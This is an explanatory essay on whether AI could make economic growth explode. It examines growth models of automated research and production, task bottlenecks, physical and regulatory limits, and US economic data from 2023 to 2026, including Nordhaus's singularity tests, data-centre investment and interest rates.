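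"Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean" identifies 28 periods since 1950 when output per person grew by more than 6% a year. Their median length was nine years, though the method could not detect periods shorter than eight years. Growth then typically fell to 2.1%, close to the world average. Only two of the periods ended in faster growth, in South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did better than most, with growth of about 3.5 to 4.5% after their booms.

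Running out of methods to copy doesn't fully explain why rapid growth slows. Brazil's output per person grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years, although its income was still far below that of the leading economies. Pritchett and Summers admit that they can predict a slowdown more confidently than they can explain it.

Their result also shows why the straight line through American growth has predicted so well. A trend fitted to Danish growth between 1890 and 1916 predicts Denmark's income in 2010 to within about 1%. But Denmark was growing at 1.9%, close to the world average, so it made little difference whether a forecaster expected that rate to continue or to return to the average. For a country growing at 9%, the two assumptions give very different forecasts.

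In 2014 Pritchett and Summers used one version of the calculation to predict that China's growth per person would be 5.0% a year for 2013–2023 and 3.3% for the following decade. At the time, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expected 6.6% a year until 2030. China's official figures imply growth of between 5 and 6% a year in the first of those decades, a little above the prediction but far below the 9.7% of the 2000s.

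China's total output grew by 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026 and exports rose by 16.4%, according to Financial Express' *China’s economy grew 4.5% in Q3* (2026). Two of the old sources of growth have weakened badly. Free Press Journal's *China GDP Growth Beats Estimates At 4.5% In Jul-Sep Quarter* (2026) reports that investment in buildings and equipment fell by 7.2% over the same months, and property investment by 20.6%. The Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika (2026) notes that the number of migrant workers rose by only 0.4% from a year earlier, to 192.7 million. China is still growing faster than the calculation predicted for this decade, but its output now takes about 15 years to double at 4.6% a year, twice as long as during the boom.

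## Economic models in which AI makes growth explode

Catch-up growth took Japan, South Korea and China to nearly 10% a year, but the leading economies could grow that fast only if invention sped up. Higher output once sped up invention by supporting more inventors, but that feedback ended with the demographic transition. If machines could do research, higher output would again lead to more research, because a company can use its revenue to buy computers within months or years.

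Economists have built several models of how AI could make growth explode. They differ mainly in how much work would be left that machines cannot do. Some AI developers already use these models in their planning. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, cites growth models as a reason to prepare for a runaway loop between AI and research.

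### When machines do the research

Semi-endogenous theory, which helps explain why American growth was steady, also shows what machines would change. Ord writes its central equation as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI, A is the software's efficiency, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. As before, β measures how quickly research gets harder. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate some of one another's work.

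With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as the software improves. Suppose instead that AI does all the research. Computing power C then supplies labour L = C · A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

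This is the growth equation that Roodman used, with λ − β as the scale exponent B. Even if nobody buys another chip, so that C is fixed, growth is hyperbolic as long as λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is greater, growth slows.

Small differences in β matter a great deal. Suppose λ is 0.6 and efficiency is growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, which multiplies it by 2.7 annually. If β is 0.4, the singularity is 1/(0.2 × 1), or 5 years, away. If β is 0.5, it is 10 years away. If β is 0.7, there is no singularity, and the growth rate falls by about 7% each time efficiency doubles.

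The step L = C · A treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper's model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Ord agrees that the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, but he thinks this may understate what could happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

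Holding λ constant is another simplification. It implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether the number goes from 100 to 200 or from 100 million to 200 million. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because only so many useful research tasks can be done at once. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce an explosion, though perhaps later.

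### Is λ greater than β?

The ratio λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, and it must exceed 1 for growth to explode. If growth has been fairly steady, researchers can in principle find the ratio by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have collected the available estimates. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the number of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If salaries make up a third of research costs and chips the rest, research effort roughly triples each year. The estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary so much that the ratio could fall on either side of 1. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a model.)

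| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement in efficiency | λ/β if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, another estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All of AI development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All of AI development, another estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The ratios in the last column are rough because staff numbers include people who do no research, and companies don't publish how much computing power they use to run AI systems that help with research.

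Even a ratio above 1 would not be enough while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also estimate how much each improvement in AI speeds up research. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the first coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision).

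The feedback thus has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain acceleration by itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a gain of 1 leads to a further gain of 0.6, then 0.36 and so on, which adds up to 2.5. Progress would settle at about two and a half times the pace that growth in staff and chips alone would produce, rather than keep accelerating. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and that the gain per point has been rising. Their estimate is therefore evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026, but much weaker evidence about the next few years.

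A single company's figures might also miss part of the feedback. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that spread between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. However, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, which adding more AI researchers does not provide.

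An acceleration could also be short. If AI improves only one of the two processes needed to train a model, the other will determine the total cost once the improved one costs almost nothing. Some improvements are also limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

AI could also help design better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that feedback from software alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone. These figures are judgements. The figure is lowest for software because software improvements have to offset diminishing returns by themselves, and highest for chip production because production can also grow by building more factories.

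### From AI research to the whole economy

Faster AI research doesn't necessarily make the economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which raise economic output. A system could become very good at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at running a hospital.

In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy examined what would happen if AI could replace human labour generally. Machines that do people's work are a form of capital, so an economy can add more of them by investing. Davidson argued that this could bring back the accelerating growth that ended with the demographic transition, and he put the chance of world growth above 30% a year by 2100 at roughly 30%. One later account treats this probability as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, while *The Transformative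 Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes it as already accounting for the chance that human-level AI arrives in time.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against too much confidence in that estimate, because it requires using growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

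One of their arguments combines better technology with more capital. Suppose that output is A · K^a, where A is now the productivity of the whole economy and K includes every machine that does the work of people. If doubling all the machines doubles output, a is 1. Growth is hyperbolic whenever

a + λ/β > 1

For the American economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/β to be about 0.32. That is far too low for research to explode by itself, but the economy would still explode if a were above 0.68, meaning that doubling the stock of machines would raise output by more than about 60%. Full automation has such a large effect in these models because each round of higher output also pays for more workers, so growth can accelerate even when ideas get harder to find very quickly.

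Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy with no technical progress, which invests its savings in AI workers and other machines. They use the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the brain performs about 10^15 calculations per second. At the hardware prices they use, a computer that powerful costs about $15,000. If it could do an average American worker's job, output would grow by 30% a year at an ordinary saving rate of 20%.

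That result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power, which Kurzweil puts between 10^14 and 10^16. At the lower end, an AI worker costs $1,500 and saving 4% of output is enough. At the upper end, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. Cheaper chips make the result more likely, but the calculation also assumes software that uses computing power as well as a brain does.

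Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed many growth models, similarly conclude that automating production matters more than automating research. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically in almost any model, even without automated research. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not be enough to cause it.

Davidson has since worked more on how AI could cause explosive growth than on how likely it is. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research fields in which progress in one helps the others and higher output funds more research in all of them. In one simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of research in other fields, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. They call the simulation simple and base it on recent trends in AI. It shows how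 strongly the feedbacks reinforce one another in their model, but not that a singularity within six years is likely. Erdil and Besiroglu don't seem to have published new odds since 2023.

### Data as a by-product of work

Current AI systems learn from examples, and many of the examples that would help them most exist only inside workplaces. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which doing any task produces data that help machines do it, so workers train the machines that replace them. The data make machines better at tasks they already do and let them take over new ones.

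If the number of machines is fixed, automation keeps slowing. The share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking, but they still do a long tail of tasks because machines are more valuable on others. If people can invest in more machines, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if extra data help less and less and no task can easily replace another.

A simplified version shows why. Let output be Y = A · K, where A is the productivity of machines and K is their number. If people save a share s of output and machines wear out at the rate d, output grows at a rate of at least s · A − d a year. Productivity rises with the amount of data, which builds up as output grows. Data don't wear out, so the productivity gains last. If A is proportional to Y^ω, where ω is any positive number, the growth rate rises as a power of output and growth is hyperbolic.

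This is a strong theoretical result because it assumes neither fast-improving technology nor easy substitution between tasks. But it assumes that enough data will eventually let machines do every task. It also gives no date for the explosion, which could be centuries away if ω is very small. Wages stagnate in the long run even as output explodes, because the benefit of better machines and the loss of tasks to them cancel out.

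### One scarce task in ten

In a paper first circulated in 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. They found that growth could explode if AI took over all of production and research, but that if people remained essential for some tasks, those tasks could hold growth back. As automated tasks get cheaper, they make up a smaller share of spending, so overall growth depends more on the tasks that improve slowly.

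A small example shows the size of the effect. An economy combines many equally important tasks, and workers are spread evenly among them. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. At 0.5, the formula for output is

output = 1 / (average of 1/y over all tasks)

where y is the amount of each task. At first every y is 1, so output is 1. Then AI makes half of the tasks free, in the sense that machines do unlimited amounts of them at no cost. For these tasks 1/y is zero. If everyone else carries on as before, the average falls to 0.5 and output doubles. Having an unlimited amount of half of the tasks brings only one doubling because the other half are as scarce as ever.

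If the people who used to do the free tasks all move to the remaining ones, each remaining task gets twice as many workers and its y rises to 2. Half of the tasks then contribute 0.5 to the average of 1/y and the rest contribute zero, so the average falls to 0.25 and output quadruples. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level, including for a lower elasticity of 0.3.

| Share of tasks made free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
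|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |

Suppose 90% of the tasks become free over twenty years and the elasticity is 0.5. If displaced workers find nothing else to do, output grows by 12% a year. If they all find work in the remaining tasks, it grows by 26% a year. The technology is the same in both cases, so the growth rate depends partly on how well people adjust to the growth.

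The second figure is probably unattainable, because it would require nine workers in ten to change tasks within twenty years. China took 32 years to move a third of its workforce out of farming, and many British handloom weavers stayed in their trade for decades after their pay collapsed. In both scenarios, the boom ends once the transition is over. Growth would continue only if the last 10% of tasks were also automated or the people doing them became more productive.

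### How fast the weak links disappear

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the American economy with an elasticity of 0.3. They call the scarce tasks "weak links" because those tasks limit total output. Software is about 2% of the economy, so an unlimited supply of what software does would raise output by only about 1%. If AI did all cognitive work, which they estimate is a third of output, output would rise by less than a fifth.

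Both figures assume that displaced workers do not move to other tasks. In the second case, half of all labour would be freed. If it moved into the remaining human tasks, the same formula would give a large one-off rise of nearly 50%, still far short of explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti also use the past to project the future. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Growth came mostly from automating more tasks. If American businesses had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then.

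In their first projection, AI continues this pattern. Automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be on the old trend. Whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3% makes little difference for 75 years. In the very long run, growth explodes in the first case and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second. People could therefore live through those 75 years without being able to tell from growth figures which outcome was coming.

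The second projection assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060. The projection starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy was not on that path at the start.

The historical estimates are less reliable than the formulas. Jones and Tonetti had no direct record of which tasks machines took over and when, so they asked ChatGPT to research it. They call this measurement heroic and the paper preliminary. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the argument from history no longer holds. The bottleneck formula doesn't depend on these estimates.

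Critics mostly object to the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the faster projection, because machines will take over tasks sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

Most of the disagreement is about how much weak links limit growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once no weak links are left. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In these models, the last 10% of tasks to be automated matter more for growth than the first 50%, even though AI that does 90% of all tasks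 would be an extraordinary achievement.

Research also has weak links, such as running clinical trials or deciding which question to ask. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field depends on how many research tasks it performs, how well it performs them and how severe the bottlenecks are. With an elasticity of 0.5, making 90% of research tasks free would speed up discovery tenfold if human researchers kept their old tasks. That increase would happen only once, whereas research effort in the equation for A keeps growing.

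Near-term forecasts are much lower. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, or under 1% in total. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. Even the higher figure is far below explosive growth, so both estimates count against forecasts of an explosion before the mid-2030s. But they cover only ten years, so they don't rule out a later acceleration or count against the models in general.

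### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The hyperbolic models let every small gain in efficiency raise the speed of research immediately. Ord shows that the predicted singularity depends on this, as well as on the power law in the equation. A slightly different equation is

dA/dt = A · log A

This gives the double exponential growth described earlier, which never becomes infinite. Ord suggests it could arise in AI research if AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their number, A. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three.

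That equation describes a narrow case, since replacing log A with even a tiny power of A brings the singularity back. Ord's more important point is that an AI system needs time to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls this period the generation time.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and that every round adds A² to it. If A grew continuously at that rate, it would become infinite by the end of the first round. When growth happens in steps, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each round takes six months, A reaches that last value in two and a half years. There is still no singularity, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

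A singularity is possible only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the first takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, they all fit into two years, and A becomes infinite by then even if each round adds only 1. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, there can be one. The gains also must not shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total.

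In practice, the rounds will stop shrinking at some point. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model may take seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower parts change too.

If each round improves AI by a constant factor, growth would speed up while the rounds get shorter, continue exponentially at a high constant rate once they reach a minimum length, and end as AI approaches some ceiling. For example, if each round doubles efficiency and the rounds shrink from a year to a month, growth would rise from one doubling a year to twelve, which multiplies efficiency by about 4,000 each year.

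This makes a mathematical singularity much less likely, but it hardly affects the case for explosive economic growth, since output can grow by 30% a year without any equation reaching infinity. It also makes local measurements less informative, because comparing the feedback with the threshold calculated by Cunningham and colleagues shows what is happening now, but not how far the generation time can fall.

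### Energy, land and the law

Physical limits are a common objection to explosive growth. Such limits exist, but some cap the size of the economy and others cap how fast it can grow. Energy use growing 30% a year would take about 120 years to match the sun's output, compared with the roughly 1,400 years that the physicist Tom Murphy calculated for 2.3% growth. The ultimate limits on size therefore leave room for decades of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply more generally that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

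Land and minerals are closer limits because investment can't create more of them. Fixed inputs like these lower a in the condition a + λ/β > 1, but they would prevent an explosion only if they accounted for more than about a third of output. The formula applies only if machines can substitute for land and minerals fairly easily. If they can't, a scarce material would limit output much as the scarce tasks do in the example.

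Construction speed is probably the most serious physical limit, because power stations, mines and chip factories take years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu found that growth stays explosive in their model when investments take a few years to pay off, but their result assumes that AI workers cost the same regardless of demand. Cunningham and colleagues think that shortages of power or capital could slow the growth of computing. Japan, South Korea and China built about as fast as any large economy has, and they grew by roughly 10% a year. Faster growth would probably require machines that can do both construction and research.

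Governments could also slow AI down deliberately. Erdil and Besiroglu take this objection more seriously than most, but doubt that regulation would prevent an explosion for long. The rules would have to stay in force in nearly every country, even though a country could gain enormously by dropping them and training AI would keep getting cheaper.

That is a good reply to a worldwide ban, but smaller rules could also limit growth. Many countries already require a qualified person to prescribe medicines or approve a building. If such rules, or customers' preference for dealing with a person, reserved a tenth of all tasks for people, output in the example could grow at most a hundredfold, even if AI could do everything. The rules would not need to mention AI or be part of a treaty. But a country that dropped them would grow faster than its neighbours, which would then be under pressure to do the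 same.

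## The economy of 2023 to 2026 tested for signs of a singularity

An economy heading for explosive growth should show signs of it beforehand. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) proposed tests for those signs and defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year. He first circulated the paper in 2015, with data that mostly ended in 2014, and concluded that a singularity was not near. Anyone can now repeat his tests with several years of data from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

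### Two ways for computing to speed up the whole economy

Few things have become cheaper as fast as computing. The cost of a standard computation fell 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, according to a Nordhaus paper excerpted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024). Nordhaus asked when such rapid progress in one area would raise growth across the economy.

His demand-side condition is that a 1% fall in the price of information goods leads people to buy more than 1% more of them. These goods then take up a growing share of spending, and the economy's growth rate moves towards theirs. If people buy less than 1% more, the share shrinks, and services that improve slowly, such as nursing, hold growth back like the scarce tasks in the bottleneck models. Light's share of spending shrank in this way, and households now spend very little on it.

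The supply-side condition concerns how easily machines can do the work of people. Suppose that labour is fixed and that capital at first receives 30% of income. Effective capital, K, is the quantity of machines multiplied by how productive they are. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25,

output = (0.3 · K^0.2 + 0.7)^5

The table compares this case with an elasticity of 0.8, where machines are a poorer substitute for workers.

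| Effective capital | Output, elasticity 1.25 | Capital's share | Output, elasticity 0.8 | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| 32 | 3.7 | 46% | 2.1 | 15% |
| 1,024 | 25 | 63% | 3.1 | 7% |
| 32,768 | 286 | 77% | 3.7 | 3% |

With labour fixed, output grows at capital's share of income times the growth rate of effective capital. If effective capital grows by 10% a year, output grows by 3% when capital's share is 30% and by 6.3% once the share has risen to 63%. Higher output also pays for more machines, which raises growth further. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.8, output never gets much above four times its starting level, however many machines there are.

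Nordhaus's simulation, which Hanson summarises in *Failed Singularity Model*, uses an elasticity of 1.25 and makes capital 10% more productive each year. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The machines only have to be able to replace workers and keep improving, whereas the models in which AI does research require machines to invent things.

### The tests then and now

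The working paper and the published article list slightly different supply-side tests. The table combines the main ones, using the working paper and a forum summary of the article, *Are we approaching the singularity?*. It shows Nordhaus's findings beside the latest American figures, whose sources follow.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Labour's falling share would fit, but has other possible causes |
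| Productivity growth speeds up | No | 2.2% a year since late 2019, against 1.5% in 2007–2019 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but about a century away | Workers' pay at 49.6% of income |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Equipment spending up at a yearly rate of 21.8% |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Yes, but over a century away | Four companies plan to invest $725 billion in 2026 |
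| Productivity speeds up outside the computer industry | No | Manufacturing up at a yearly rate of 0.3% |
| Wage growth speeds up | No | Real hourly pay up 1.0% in a year |

Neither of the two positive results came from the demand side. The published list also includes a fall in the price of capital goods, but Nordhaus found that capital goods other than computers were getting cheaper only slowly.

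The waiting times come from extending recent trends in a straight line, which is an odd way to date an acceleration. In Nordhaus's numerical example, growth begins to accelerate only when capital's share passes 80%, and information capital would take more than a century to get there at the pace of 1960–2012. One participant in the forum discussion also thought the method relied on a small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about the form technological change would take. The tests are still useful as warning signs, even if the dates aren't useful, because in this model the shares shift for decades before growth takes off.

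### Faster productivity growth, within the usual range

US gross domestic product grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At 4.3% a year, the economy would double in about 16 years. One quarter is a poor guide to the trend, though, because growth varies widely between quarters. In 2025 it was 0.1% in the first quarter, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026).

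Output per hour worked is a better measure for this purpose. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, while hours worked barely changed. Over the whole year it rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The quarterly figure was probably too low, because it came out before GDP was revised upward.

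The longer comparison is more informative. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, so Nordhaus's test would now be weakly positive. But nearly half of that period came before ChatGPT, so AI can't be responsible for all of the improvement. Growth is also still below the 2.8% a year that Gordon gives for output per hour in the fifty years after 1920. Nordhaus's test would give the same result for a passing boom as for the early stage of a singularity, and productivity growth did rise temporarily during the computer boom of the late 1990s.

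Measured growth depends partly on the prices of information goods. Suppose companies spend 10% more on software than a year earlier. If software prices rose by 5%, they bought about 5% more software, but if prices fell by 5%, about 16% more. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put US third-quarter growth at 3.4% and later raised it to 4.3%. According to Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had revised software prices. The growth figure may change again for the same reason.

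### Labour's share of income at a record low

Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The year 2026 is on course to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. A separate measure for nonfarm businesses stood at 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

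This test has moved most clearly in the direction Nordhaus described, but slowly. Labour's share was about 58% in 1970 and has fallen by an average of 0.15 percentage points a year since then. At that rate it would take around 200 years to reach 20%, the point at which growth accelerates in his example. Even if it fell by a full point a year from now on, it would take about 30 years.

The decline also began long before AI could do much. Elise Gould, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, blames workers' weak bargaining power, and Common Dreams adds globalisation, corporate consolidation and falling union membership. The rest of income includes sales taxes and the earnings of the self-employed, so not all of it is a return on capital.

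Pay is harder to interpret. In Nordhaus's model, workers become scarce relative to machines, so wages rise quickly even as labour's share of income shrinks. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, wages stagnate while output grows explosively. Weak wage growth is therefore evidence against only the kind of singularity Nordhaus models. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year, half as fast as productivity, but consumer prices were also rising quickly. Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports that American drivers were paying 42% more for petrol because of the war with Iran.

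### Building data centres

Investment has changed more than anything else on Nordhaus's list. Business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Equipment is about a twentieth of US output, so this increase adds roughly one percentage point to growth, before subtracting imported equipment.

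Much of the money goes into data centres. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that, after their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before. That is a little over 2% of annual US output, although some of the spending takes place abroad. If this spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would match US output within about eight years, so its growth must slow soon unless the rest of the economy starts growing much faster.

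On Hanson's account, a new growth mode would start like this, as a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. But railways and the internet also attracted investment booms, and building something counts towards GDP whether or not it proves useful. In dpa-AFX's *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics expects growth in 2027 to beat most forecasts, but to rely increasingly on investment in AI and defence. Khaleej Times describes growing doubts about how companies will pay for this investment, and a fall in share prices led by AI companies.

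### Capabilities that double every few months

Measures of what AI can do show much faster change. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019.

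A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's results for recent models by up to a fifth. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it reports only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, tested that March. Other estimates from 2026 put the doubling time closer to four months. The tasks come mainly from software and related fields, and a system that fails half the time needs someone to check its work.

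Even perfect measurements of this kind couldn't be compared directly with economic growth. A doubling every 89 days multiplies the horizon about 17-fold in a year, but buyers don't pay by the length of the task. As with the falling price of computation, the effect on economic growth depends on how much people spend on the product.

Adoption is slower. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If that pace continued, half of all firms would use it by early 2031. That would be faster than the spread of electric motors, which took about two decades to go from 5% to half of factory power. But the survey counts firms that only draft a few emails with AI the same as firms that have reorganised around it.

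AI's effects should appear first in programming, because AI is especially good at it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. The first two numbers are compatible if writing code accounts for a little over a third of the work behind a release and everything else takes as long as before. Making the coding 2.8 times as fast would then raise releases by about 30%.

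The lack of downloads is a different problem, because downloads depend on whether anyone wants the additional software. If users already have enough, cheaper programming brings the economy closer to the unfavourable version of Nordhaus's demand-side condition. The figures may also miss software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

### Fewer jobs for the young, few layoffs

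In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published an update on AI and employment whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement". They found one clear exception in the occupations most exposed to AI, where employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below that of their peers. The first people affected seem to be those trying to start a career, whereas restructuring in China hit middle-aged workers hardest.

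Other evidence shows no general effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of Danish workers with official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in eleven exposed occupations. Its data come from before the spread of coding agents, so they don't show what has happened since. But in the United States, new claims for unemployment benefits were at a 57-year low in November 2026, and layoffs had hardly changed.

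An employment gap can open among young workers with few layoffs if firms hire fewer beginners. The number of jobs then falls only as older workers leave, so total employment may change little for years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figure compares groups, so it doesn't show how many jobs AI has removed. Some of the missing young workers may have found work in other occupations.

### What interest rates reveal about expectations

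Output statistics describe the past, but interest rates also depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy.

A person who will be twice as rich next year has less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less by then. To persuade this person to lend, a borrower has to offer a high return. Economists write this as

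real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1 and impatience is 1%, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. The threat of extinction works in the same direction. People who think they have a 5% chance of dying each year, with everyone else, would want about 5 points more before they put money aside.

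In an earlier online version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly underestimating it. In the second case, anyone who recognized the error could make money by betting that rates would rise.

Long-term real rates have since risen. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 1.5% at the start of 2023 and around 2.5% in 2025. Both yields are far below 31%, so investors as a group don't expect explosive growth to begin soon and continue for decades.

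This evidence is weaker against the belief that an explosion is merely possible. Suppose investors give a probability p to explosive growth or extinction before a 30-year bond matures. In either case the repayment is worth almost nothing to them, so the bond's price falls by the fraction p. Spread over 30 years, the effect on the yearly interest rate is small:

| Chance within 30 years | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
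|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

The rise of about one point since early 2023 is thus what a new 25% chance would produce. But government borrowing, heavy investment or a change in central bank policy could easily produce it too, so nobody can infer the probability from the bond market. Short-term rates are even harder to interpret. In September 2026, because of inflation, which stood at 3.6% that month, the Federal Reserve raised its rate for the first time in three years. The AI boom can also raise rates even if no investor expects a singularity, because companies that build data centres compete for money and materials.

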